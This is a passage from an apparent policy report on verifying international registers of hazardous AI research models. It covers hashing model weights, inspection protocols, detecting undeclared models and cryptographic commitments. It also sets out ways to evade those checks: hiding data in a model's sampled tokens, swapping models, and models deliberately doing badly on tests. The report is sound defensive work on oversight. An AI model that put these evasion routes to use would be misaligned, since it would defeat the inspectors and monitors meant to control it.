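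New START's negotiators had the same problem with cameras and radiation detectors. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host could impound any equipment it thought could do something unrelated to the inspection. The host supplied the camera, and its escort took the photographs. Inspectors confirmed the position of missile silos with the host's satellite receivers. They could first test two receivers at two known places, one chosen by each side, and then seal them in a case until they reached the silo.

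The rules for radiation detectors were stricter. A host that wanted to use its own detectors to show that an object was not nuclear first had to let the other side buy or examine one of each model. It then brought up to three sets to the airport or other point of entry, where the inspectors could partly take them apart, test them with a neutron source and seal them. On later visits, inspectors chose which sealed sets to use.

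Two governments could jointly build a hashing machine in a similar way. They could order a batch of identical computers, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and seal the rest. Before each inspection, both sides would test a sealed machine on files whose hashes they already knew. This would catch faults and clumsy tampering, but a machine can pass every test and still report a false hash when a file contains a secret signal.

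The chips are the hardest part to check. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture to be sufficient against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could change the chemical make-up of a few transistors or swap the silicon inside a package, and a software update could not repair the damage. Baker and colleagues say more research is needed on small computing clusters that both sides can secure, tamper-proof enclosures, and ways to match a finished chip to its published design. Until that research makes substantial progress, they expect that states could probably get around monitoring built into or attached to AI chips.

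It may be easier to avoid shared chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a design for monitoring data-centre traffic in which each side trusts only its own computers. The two sides' computers connect through an optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in one fibre between two others and has no electronics to tamper with. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

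The same arrangement should work for hashing stored files. The laboratory would send a model down a fibre, and the splitter would deliver one copy to the inspectors' machine and one to the laboratory's. Both machines would compute the hash. The inspectors' machine could send out results only through another fibre with a splitter, so the laboratory would see everything that left. Sixty hashes take up less than two kilobytes, and the laboratory would already know what each one should be, so almost no other information could be hidden in the output. After the inspection, the laboratory could destroy the machine's disks and memory.

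The splitter can't show where the file came from. The laboratory could feed the fibre from a hidden computer in the next room while cluster B holds something else. To confirm the declared location, inspectors would have to follow the cable or choose a disk and watch someone connect it.

### Whether the running model is the declared file

After the inspectors hash HRM-0164, the laboratory could still load a different model when they ask to question it. The inspectors need evidence that the answers come from the file they hashed.

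With both sides in the same building, the simplest check is to run the model on both the inspectors' machine and the laboratory's. The inspectors' machine has already received the file through the splitter and hashed it, so it can load that copy and answer the same questions as the laboratory's machine. If both use the deterministic settings that make exact replay of training possible, the answers should match word for word. Each machine needs enough AI chips to hold the model, which means at least two H100s for a 140-gigabyte model.

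If the answers differ, the two sides could argue about whose machine is at fault. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to settle this when at least one machine is honest. The two machines compare their results halfway through the calculation. If these agree, the error came later; otherwise it came earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half narrows a million steps to one in about 20 rounds, and anyone can then check that step on a third computer.

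A trusted execution environment would let the inspectors get similar evidence without their own copy of the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the usual procedure. The inspectors send a fresh random number. The processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the program it has loaded and signs it together with the number, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Because the number is new each time, the host can't reuse an old signed measurement. Scher and Thiergart propose that the measurement also cover the weights, so that inspectors could compare it with a hash they already have.

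In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this mostly solved in principle and one to four years from being ready. They warned that Nvidia had not designed its version to resist advanced physical attacks, which a state that owns the building could carry out without time pressure. The *Summary* of their work, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in March 2026, still expects basic versions soon and repeats the doubts about their security.

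*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges the technology better suited to checks on a single AI chip until versions that protect whole clusters are ready for routine use. That is a problem for the invented laboratory, whose models each need 140 gigabytes of memory, because an H100 has 80. An eight-bit copy would just fit, but it would have a different hash. The study also notes that attackers can learn secrets from a chip's power use and timing, and that owners have to replace the hardware if someone breaks its built-in cryptography. Replacing it could be expensive after the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

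Splitting the calculation into blocks might get around the memory limit. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a provider records hashes of the data at the boundaries between blocks, and a customer checks chosen blocks by rerunning them in trusted execution environments. Each block can run separately, so several chips could share the work. The stored data must match its hash exactly, but the recomputed numbers only have to agree within a tolerance.

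Cryptographic proofs of inference (running a trained model) don't depend on trusted hardware. A full proof shows that every step of a run used the committed weights, but producing one typically takes at least a thousand times as much computation as the run itself. Anchuri and colleagues cite about 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, one machine would need about four months to produce proofs for 200 questions on each of 60 models of that size. The laboratory's models are five times as large.

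Their own method, from March 2026, cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of each run. A neural network calculates in layers, and the value a<sub>j</sub> of each unit comes from the units that feed into it:

a<sub>j</sub> = φ(Σ w<sub>ij</sub>a<sub>i</sub>)

Here w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and φ is a fixed function. The laboratory first commits to the weights with a Merkle tree. It then runs the model on a question and commits to the value of every unit in the same way. The inspectors pick a random unit in the last layer. The laboratory reveals that unit's value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the inspectors check that these satisfy the equation. They then pick one of the feeding units at random and repeat the check, working back layer by layer until they reach the question.

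Anchuri and colleagues found that they had to follow a whole path, because a substituted model could often be detected only in the later layers. In tests on an image classifier and a seven-billion-weight language model, the method caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the committed model. Several attempts to forge the values also failed. This is weaker than a mathematical guarantee, and the method would be less reliable for a register, since two checkpoints from the same experiment may behave almost identically. The method also reveals the weights and values along each path. Inspectors who ran thousands of checks could collect many of the weights, so the laboratory would want to limit the number of checks.

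During a visit, running the model on two machines is probably the most practical choice. It needs no new cryptography, and each side can rely on equipment it brought itself. Signed measurements and lightweight proofs would be more useful between visits, when inspectors have to check remotely whether the laboratory is still running the model they hashed.

### Testing the declared behaviour

Before the visit, both sides would agree on the subjects of the questions, how many to ask and how to score the answers. The inspectors should keep the exact questions sealed until they have hashed the model. Otherwise the laboratory could train a model to give the expected answers to those questions and behave differently on others.

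Suppose the laboratory has recorded that HRM-0164 gives harmful answers to 40% of medical questions. If that rate is correct and the inspectors ask 200 new questions, the result will usually fall between 33% and 47% because of chance. A result of 38% would support the entry. A result of 5% would suggest a different model, a different scoring method or a hidden trigger that the questions didn't contain.

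The inspectors should also give the model a short set of tests in other dangerous fields, because medical questions would not reveal an undeclared ability to carry out cyberattacks. They should compare its scores with those of the declared base model. Fine-tuning on 6,000 medical answers shouldn't make a model better at breaking into computers, so a large improvement would contradict the entry. A model that deliberately does badly on the tests could still go undetected.

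Cryptography doesn't remove the need for careful testing. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) found that cryptographic certificates of a model's properties can guarantee less in practice than they appear to in theory.

Loading a model, asking it 200 questions and scoring the answers might take ten minutes. Testing 60 models would take ten hours and testing all 400 nearly three days, so sampling saves considerable time here. But the sampling formula assumes that the test always detects a false entry. If the behaviour test detects only half of them, the chance of finding at least one of eight false entries in a sample of 60 falls from 73% to about 47%.

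When a result looks wrong, the inspectors should first repeat the test with the laboratory's own prompt format and settings, since these can change a model's answers substantially. If the discrepancy remains, they can replay the model's training from the declared data. If the replay produces the declared file, the laboratory probably described its training honestly but measured the result badly. If it doesn't, the inspectors have a specific contradiction to raise with the laboratory and a reason to check the other nine checkpoints from the same experiment.

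## Looking for models that were not declared

Inspectors could hash all 400 of the invented laboratory's declared models in a day and find every entry correct, while a 401st model lay on a disk in a researcher's desk. Sampling the register more heavily would not find it, because the register lists only the models the laboratory declared. A laboratory with something to hide would leave out its most hazardous model, so a register that is 99.75% complete may still omit the model inspectors most need to find.

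A state can prove that it has an ability by demonstrating it, as countries have done by detonating a nuclear weapon. It has no comparable way to prove that none of its laboratories is doing a certain kind of work. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Inspectors can partly address the problem by tracking something that hidden work needs and that exists in a known, limited quantity, such as AI chips. If they know how many chips a country has and can account for most of what the chips do, only the remainder is available for undeclared work, although a tiny remainder is enough for most hazardous research models.

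### Why computing limits miss most research models

The standard estimate of six operations per weight per token has two parts. Running the model on a token takes two operations per weight, and working backwards to find how each weight should change takes four. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes all 70 billion weights of its base model on 10 million tokens, over three times as much text as experiment 17 used. The run takes

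6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations

This is about 1/2,400 of the 10<sup>22</sup> operations at which monitoring begins in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100 chips would finish the training in about four and a half minutes. The laboratory would have to train this model on about 24 billion tokens to reach the threshold.

Training an adapter takes even less computing, because the program does not have to calculate changes to the base model's weights, which saves about two of the six operations. Training one for a 14-billion-weight model on the same 10 million tokens would take about ten minutes on a single H100. Adapters are also small. The published model organism's rank-1 adapter takes up 38 kilobytes, and a rank-32 version would take up 1.2 megabytes. Someone who copies a hazardous model, or removes its refusals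 by editing the weights, does no training at all.

Looking for the chips themselves does not help much either. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching power grids, and estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 16 chips draw about 21 kilowatts, and the fine-tuning run above would use about 1.5 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as one dishwasher cycle.

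Baker and colleagues limit their verification plan to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They warn that small uses could go undetected within the margins of error of power meters and other sensors. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of what 16 chips did in a week, the missing 1% would be 101 minutes, enough for 22 training runs of four and a half minutes each. If training were six times slower in practice, three runs would still fit.

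The draft's thresholds can't also be used to find research models, but this isn't a flaw, because they are meant to stop the development of superintelligence.

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Inspectors could instead watch for a model, or the results of experiments on it, leaving the building. Cankaya and colleagues propose a traffic-hashing system that would let inspectors do this. Inspectors could choose any hash, and the operator would have to show that declared work generated the data behind it. The system would sit where a data centre decrypts incoming traffic and encrypts outgoing traffic. To block hidden messages, it would overwrite parts of each packet that the sender could choose freely, such as port numbers, with random numbers from a digital coin toss. It would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry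 a message too.

Checking the data sent out of a cluster could expose a model sent without a declared transfer, or a stream of answers from an undeclared model. It would not directly prevent an undeclared training run inside the cluster. The operator would have to keep everything it sent, up to 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The system also depends on data having no other way out, including by radio or through the power lines.

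Nobody has yet tested the complete design on hardware, and calculations show one large gap in it. A language model chooses partly at random among possible next words, and an operator could steer those choices to encode a secret message. If inspectors replay the answers but have to tolerate small rounding differences, the operator can still send about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. For 200,000 busy chips, that is about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

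A small laboratory has much less capacity for this, but it may not need much. Sixteen chips working at the same rate would take 11 years to send out a 140-gigabyte model this way, but only about 95 seconds to send a 38-kilobyte adapter. Deterministic settings, which make replay exact, could remove most of this capacity. An operator could still send information by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, but even with 200,000 chips, sending the adapter that way would take most of a year.

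Traffic recording is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a few large sites with full-size hazardous models, but it would do nothing about a model made elsewhere.

### Comparing experiments with logs

Clusters usually have scheduling software that records who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. Inspectors can compare those records with the declared experiments. If each of the invented laboratory's 40 experiments took ten minutes on 16 chips, together they used about 107 chip-hours. If the scheduler recorded 130 chip-hours, the other 23 would be enough for eight more runs. Crashed jobs and debugging might explain the difference, so the inspectors would ask to see what the extra jobs produced.

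Access logs can help narrow the search. A program that fine-tunes the base model has to read all 140 gigabytes of it, and a full fine-tune normally ends by writing another 140 gigabytes. If the storage system recorded both and the register has no matching run, the inspectors can ask about that specific event. Training an adapter leaves a much smaller trace, because the program reads the same base model but writes only a small file.

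Nuclear inspectors do similar accounting. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how a nuclear facility must list every item of material it holds, with its form, quantity and location. The IAEA combines these lists with its own measurements to look for missing material. The opening stock, plus arrivals and minus departures, should equal the closing stock. This method suits chip-hours, because each one can be used only once, but not files, because anyone can add to the stock by copying them.

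The comparison requires complete logs, and the laboratory must protect them from the start so that nobody can edit them before a visit. The comparison also works only on machines the inspectors know about. A researcher who rents 16 chips elsewhere for half an hour leaves no record in the laboratory's logs. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals, but a bill this small would be easy to miss.

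### Publications

Researchers sometimes publish results for models that their institution did not declare. If a paper gives results for 12 checkpoints and the register lists only 10, the inspectorate can ask about the other two without visiting the institution.

The IAEA already searches public sources systematically. Its software looks for chosen keywords in news reports, journals, company announcements and social media, and adds new items twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items and correct the tags. Krawec rates a similar system for AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

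Such a system would mainly find undeclared models from careless or open laboratories. A secret programme publishes nothing, although a lack of publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov suspected an American bomb project because American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects. Both depend heavily on how many people know the secret. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person had a 2% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, a project with 287 people would almost certainly produce a report that year, while a project with eight people would have a 15% chance. The 2% figure is invented, and a government could lower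 the real chance by choosing loyal staff and watching them.

As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will know about an undeclared model. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer hiding a model could remove this training, but that would involve at least one more person who might talk.

Whistleblowers can report an omission only if they know what their laboratory declared. Employees should therefore be able to look up their laboratory's entries in confidence. Baker and colleagues similarly propose letting employees see some of their employer's claims. They also suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for an employer to suppress a report. The draft by Scher and colleagues would void any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent a report,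 and would protect the whistleblower's family. It does not offer payment, which some governments might see as bribing their citizens to defect. Payment does seem to help in domestic law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

A cheaper measure would be to have five or more employees from different parts of a laboratory regularly sign a statement that the register is complete. Scher proposes such statements for banned research but concedes that they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would still give several people at an honest laboratory a reason to look for forgotten checkpoints.

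Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit informants without the target state's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But an agency may refuse to reveal how it knows, and other governments then have to decide whether to believe it.

The draft forbids parties to interfere with one another's technical monitoring or to use deliberate concealment to impede it. This ban would need careful wording if applied to a register, because laboratories should encrypt hazardous models to protect them from theft. A treaty could allow laboratories to encrypt declared models and still treat an owner's refusal to open an encrypted disk as grounds for an inspection.

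### Challenge inspections

A tip is much more useful if inspectors can act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), argue that such powers go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This could work for large data centres, but a five-minute fine-tune is unlikely to trigger an inspection.

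Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously. The council at first consists only of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it.

The draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in any country and gives the inspected country 24 hours to grant access. The invented laboratory could send away all its models in about half that time and spend the rest wiping disks. The draft lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but it has no rule for network cables. As in a routine inspection, the laboratory would first have to be ordered to freeze its storage, and here also to disconnect the site. A dishonest laboratory might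 disobey, but it would know that the access logs and its own staff could reveal this.

Inspectors could search a laboratory's disks in less than a day if they had the hash of the suspected file. If they had only a rumour, they would have to ask the laboratory to explain every unknown file, and they could still miss a copy that a researcher was carrying on a portable drive. Scher suggests that an international judge, accepted by the host country, could issue search warrants for particular buildings, computers and files. Governments might accept this more readily than a general right of entry, but the search would work only if the judge acted quickly and nobody warned the laboratory.

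### Who should inspect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. States in two-party treaties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. Hundreds of states can't easily organise inspections of one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

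International institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did. But all ten clauses protecting satellites and other national monitoring, and all seven bans on concealment, came from two-party treaties. It would be new for an AI treaty with many members to contain such clauses.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend an international body that relies mainly on continuous monitoring of things like power grids and chip exports, and makes visits when something looks wrong. Their figures describe what negotiators chose, so they can't be used to judge which choices worked. An inspectorate for hazardous research models should probably rely less on such monitoring, since power and chip data would miss nearly all of them. It would get more from people who can read a training log and notice what is missing. These people would be difficult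 to hire because international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Evaluating a state as a whole

Most of the evidence these methods produce would be too weak to support an accusation. The IAEA has the same problem, and deals with it by evaluating each state as a whole about once a year. According to Krawec, the agency compares three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including public sources and reports from other governments. An evaluation of the invented laboratory's country might turn up the following.

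| Stream | Finding | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| State's declarations | The filed training settings save 12 checkpoints per experiment, but the register has ten | The program deleted two early ones |
| Inspections | The cluster's logs contain 23 unexplained chip-hours | Some jobs crashed |
| Other information | A researcher's conference talk describes a model that matches no entry | The model belongs to a partner |

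Suppose inspectors initially put the chance that a laboratory has undeclared models at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then make three findings, each three times as likely at a laboratory with undeclared models as at an honest one. If the findings are independent, each one triples the odds, which brings them to 27 to 19, or a chance of about 59%. That would justify a visit, though it wouldn't prove that the laboratory has undeclared models.

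The calculation is badly wrong if the findings share a cause. One abandoned experiment with poor records might explain the missing checkpoints, the chip-hours and the talk. The three findings would then be little stronger as evidence than one, and the chance would be about 14%. Analysts would need to check for shared causes before combining the findings, and some of their numbers would be guesses.

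The response to a suspected undeclared model should match the strength of the evidence. Baker and colleagues list increasingly burdensome steps, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. More intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the computing cluster and partial penalties could follow.

### Whether an incomplete register is worth having

A sceptic could accept all of this and still conclude that the register is worthless. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheat will exploit that part. Here the weakest part is the search for a small undeclared model. Dishonest laboratories would leave their most hazardous models off the register while honest ones complied, and governments might relax because the register looked in order.

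A register can deter cheating even if most omissions go undetected. A laboratory that hides a model has to keep it hidden for as long as anyone has a copy or remembers it, and one leak could expose the breach. If inspectors had five independent methods, each with a 10% chance of detecting an omission, their combined chance would be 41%. A laboratory could then expect to lose by hiding a model if the penalty were more than about two and a half times the gain. US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 missile treaty on similar grounds, telling senators that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but that the treaty's successive layers of checks were good enough.

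To prove a breach from a leaked model file, the inspectorate would also have to establish that nobody had declared the model and who had held it. If the model descends from a company's private base model, lineage tests could narrow the suspects to those with access to that base. If it descends from a public model, almost anyone could have made it, and the inspectors would need logs, e-mails or a witness to connect it to a laboratory.

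The deterrence argument is strongest for universities and companies. Leaving out a model saves them only a little paperwork and some questions about their research, so even a small chance of losing a licence or a grant should persuade most of them to declare it. The argument is much weaker for a government that wants a deceptive model for its intelligence service. The possible gain is larger, a few trusted people can do the work, and the government controls many of the records that inspectors would need. If that government declares no such model, rivals should not take this as evidence that it has none.

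## What declarations reveal to rivals and how to limit it

Rivals can learn from an honest declaration. Anyone who reads entry HRM-0164 learns that the laboratory has its own 70-billion-weight model, is testing two ways to catch harmful medical advice, and keeps the files on storage cluster B. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the US and Chinese governments would both read every such entry.

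Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because the inspectors needed to prove compliance would also see things that could help an enemy. Fear of cheating isn't a sufficient explanation, they add, because a state could always let in enough inspectors to prove that it was complying, yet states often refuse.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period, secret work succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring detects it with probability τ. Let S be the most the monitoring state can offer in return for compliance, G the gain from new weapons and k the cost of the secret work. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state complies when

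[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a cheater risks, multiplied by the chance of losing it because monitoring detects the work or the finished weapons become visible. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With the invented values S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and λ = 10%, monitoring has to detect at least 44% of cheating. If secret work succeeds 15% of the time instead of 10%, the minimum rises to 76%.

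Monitoring must reveal enough to detect cheating, but if it reveals too much, the other state may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both limits. According to Coe and Vaynman, no such level exists when the weapon is small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or close to other secrets. Hazardous research models have all of these features, since a laboratory can make one in minutes and keep it on the same disks as its commercial products.

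Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Even so, American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. An AI inspectorate could likewise be wrong to assume that a laboratory refusing to open a room was hiding a violation.

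### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. American officials usually spoke of 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors. They later thought eight to ten would be enough to deter cheating (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

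The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections were enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American history. He gave a more specific reason in his memoirs, writing that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

At the time, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that the difference between three and seven inspections could not matter much to either country. The governments never agreed on a number, and on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

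Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on this dispute to warn designers of AI agreements. He points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical calculations. His example is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. He expects that a state afraid of spying would restrict the data it provides, which would give its rival more doubts about compliance. Opponents of the agreement would then use those doubts to demand more access, and the fear of spying would grow.

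Better AI could let rivals learn more from declarations, because the analysis that helps a state detect violations also helps it infer secrets from harmless-looking reports. A state therefore has to consider what rivals might infer from its old declarations using the AI systems available ten years later.

### Leakage, field by field

A plain hash lets a rival identify any base model that the laboratory downloaded, because the rival can hash every model on a public site and look for matches. Nobody can work back from a hash to the weights, but a spy who has already copied an unlabelled file could look up its hash in the declaration and learn that the copy is complete, which experiment it came from and what fault it has.

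Hashes could also expose a theft. If a Chinese laboratory declared a base model with the same hash as an unreleased American one, the American company would know that its weights had leaked. A thief would therefore leave the stolen model out of the register, or change one bit to alter its hash before declaring it.

The deterministic settings that make exact replay possible can also help a rival work out how a model was trained. If a laboratory fine-tuned a public base model, a rival could train the same model on a likely dataset and compare the hash of the result with the declared one. At ten minutes per attempt on 16 chips, it could test about 1,000 recipes a week. This doesn't work on HRM-0164 unless the rival has the laboratory's private base model.

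The lineage field reveals unreleased models and when they came into use. All 40 of the invented laboratory's experiments have the same parent. If entries filed from May 2027 onward listed a different parent, a rival would know that the laboratory was using a new base model, perhaps months before customers did. The number of entries filed each month would also show the pace of the research.

Training data and purpose show which weaknesses the laboratory knows about. The full purpose statement for experiment 17 includes a prediction that one auditing method will miss the fault until checkpoint 6. Someone who wanted to get a harmful model past auditors who use that method would learn to keep the training short. Some datasets also contain information about private individuals. Baker and colleagues say verification should protect this information, as well as the secrets of companies and states.

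The holder field gives a thief the site, the storage cluster and the names of eight people to bribe or hack, and the retention date shows how long the thief has to steal the model. A declaration may also embarrass a government by showing how little it has. Between the world wars, Britain opposed arms inspections partly because they would show how far its military stocks had run down, which the head of its navy ministry, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, called the "bareness of the cupboard."

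### Salted commitments

A laboratory can fix the contents of an entry on a certain date without showing them to anyone. It joins the entry to a salt, which is a secret random number, and files only the hash of the two together:

commitment = H(salt, entry)

To open the commitment later, the laboratory reveals the salt and the entry, and inspectors recompute the hash. A good commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can learn the entry from it, and binding, meaning the laboratory can't open it as a different entry. Hiding depends on the salt, because many entries are easy to guess, and binding depends on the hash function's resistance to collisions.

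If the declaration form uses standard wording, a rival could realistically list 10,000 plausible purposes for a hazardous model. Without a salt, the rival can hash all 10,000 and see which one matches the declared hash. A good graphics card computes about ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so the search would take about a millionth of a second.

With a 256-bit salt, each of those purposes has 2<sup>256</sup> possible commitments, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. A computer that tried 10<sup>21</sup> a second would need about 4 × 10<sup>48</sup> years to try them all for a single purpose. The salt has to be long because a 32-bit salt would multiply the rival's work by only 4.3 billion, and the same graphics card would finish in about 72 minutes.

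Every field needs its own salt. If a laboratory used one salt throughout, two entries with the same purpose would have the same commitment, and opening either would expose the salt for all the others. The laboratory also has to keep its salts safe, because it can't open a commitment without them. A treaty should count a commitment that the laboratory can't open as a missing declaration, so that the laboratory can't avoid disclosure by claiming to have lost the salt.

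Commitments still show how many entries a laboratory files and when. The laboratory could hide this by filing the same number every week, adding dummy entries to make up the total. A bigger drawback is that sealing the register makes it less useful. If testers discovered a dangerous ability in a base model, for example, the inspectorate could no longer find its descendants by searching for a hash and would have to ask every laboratory to open its lineage fields.

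### An escrow for North Korea's nuclear sites

Philippe and colleagues combined such commitments with their hash tree for North Korea into what they call an escrow, which would let the country reveal its nuclear sites one at a time. The United States wanted a full list of the sites before making concessions, but North Korea feared that the list would help the Americans plan an attack if the talks failed.

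Each site's entry has an outer and an inner message. The outer message contains a random number chosen by North Korea, which serves as the salt, and another supplied by the inspectors, which proves that North Korea prepared the commitment after receiving it. It also contains basic facts, such as the site's type and coordinates, and the hash of the inner message. The inner message gives details such as the number of warheads and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer message during negotiations and the inner one just before an inspection.

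The tree's 151,200 leaves match a map grid of seven degrees by six, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude (7 × 6 × 60<sup>2</sup>). The program writes a point's two grid numbers in binary and joins them into an 18-digit key. For example, 420 and 360 become 110100100 and 101101000. Each digit gives the direction at one fork in the tree, so a key leads to exactly one leaf.

Philippe and colleagues expected North Korea to have only 100 to 200 sites to declare. The tree's other 151,000 or so leaves would contain commitments to "nothing here". Outsiders couldn't distinguish these from the commitments for declared sites, so the tree wouldn't show how many sites exist or where they are.

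The empty leaves also let North Korea prove that a site is not on its list. If American satellites spotted suspicious activity, the United States could ask North Korea to open the leaf for those coordinates. If the leaf contained a site, the two sides would schedule an inspection. If it was empty, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. It couldn't add the site after receiving the request, because that would change the root.

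The United States would gain confidence faster if inspectors could choose sites at random, but North Korea might prefer to start with sites that were already known. The escrow works with either approach, and inspecting one site reveals nothing about the others.

### An escrow for models

A model's hash can take the place of coordinates, which models lack. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, each of which determines the branch at one fork in the tree, so the whole hash leads to a single leaf. An inspector who finds a file on a disk can hash it and ask the laboratory to open the leaf at that position. The laboratory must then prove whether it declared the file.

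A tree with 2<sup>256</sup> leaves is too large to store, but nearly all of it is empty, so a program can use a standard value for every empty branch and calculate only the paths that lead to real entries. For 400 models, this takes at most about 100,000 hashes, which a computer can calculate in well under a second. A proof needs up to 256 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about eight kilobytes.

These proofs leak a little information, since an inspector could use them to estimate the size of the register. With 400 models, the branches next to any path are mostly occupied for the first eight or nine forks and empty after that. Dummy entries would make the estimate less accurate. Philippe and colleagues also point to zero-knowledge sets, an older cryptographic method that can prove whether an item is in a set without revealing anything else, including the set's size.

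Inspectors could not use this tree to draw a random sample, because a random position would almost certainly be empty. The laboratory would need a second tree with, say, 512 numbered places for its 400 entries and 112 dummies. Each leaf in the hash tree should include the entry's number, so that inspectors can check that the same entry appears in both trees. Otherwise the laboratory could put its most hazardous model only in the hash tree. No random draw would find it there, but it would still count as declared if someone found the file.

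The numbered tree could hold entries in layers, each with its own salt. For HRM-0164, a reasonable arrangement might be the following.

| Layer | Contents | When the laboratory opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | Broad type of fault, retention date | When inspectors draw the entry |
| Middle | Hash of the weights, base model, holders and places | At the start of the visit |
| Inner | Training data, purpose and protocol | In the room, if inspectors need to test the description |

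Rivals could abuse the right to ask about a hash. A spy with a stolen file could ask whether the laboratory had declared it, and a "yes" would confirm that the file was genuine. Inspectors should therefore ask only about files they found during an inspection or received with a credible report, and the inspectorate should record every question.

The check detects only exact copies of declared files. If someone flips one bit of HRM-0164, the new hash leads to an empty leaf, and the laboratory can truthfully prove that it never declared that exact file. Inspectors would then have to investigate it like any other unmatched file. Giving each tensor its own leaf would catch some partial matches, but it would also show which models share parts.

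An empty leaf is also less informative for models than for nuclear sites. North Korea's empty leaf would be a claim about a place, which inspectors could visit. A laboratory's empty leaf shows only that the file isn't in its declaration, and the file could still be on any disk in the country.

### Passports for warheads and models

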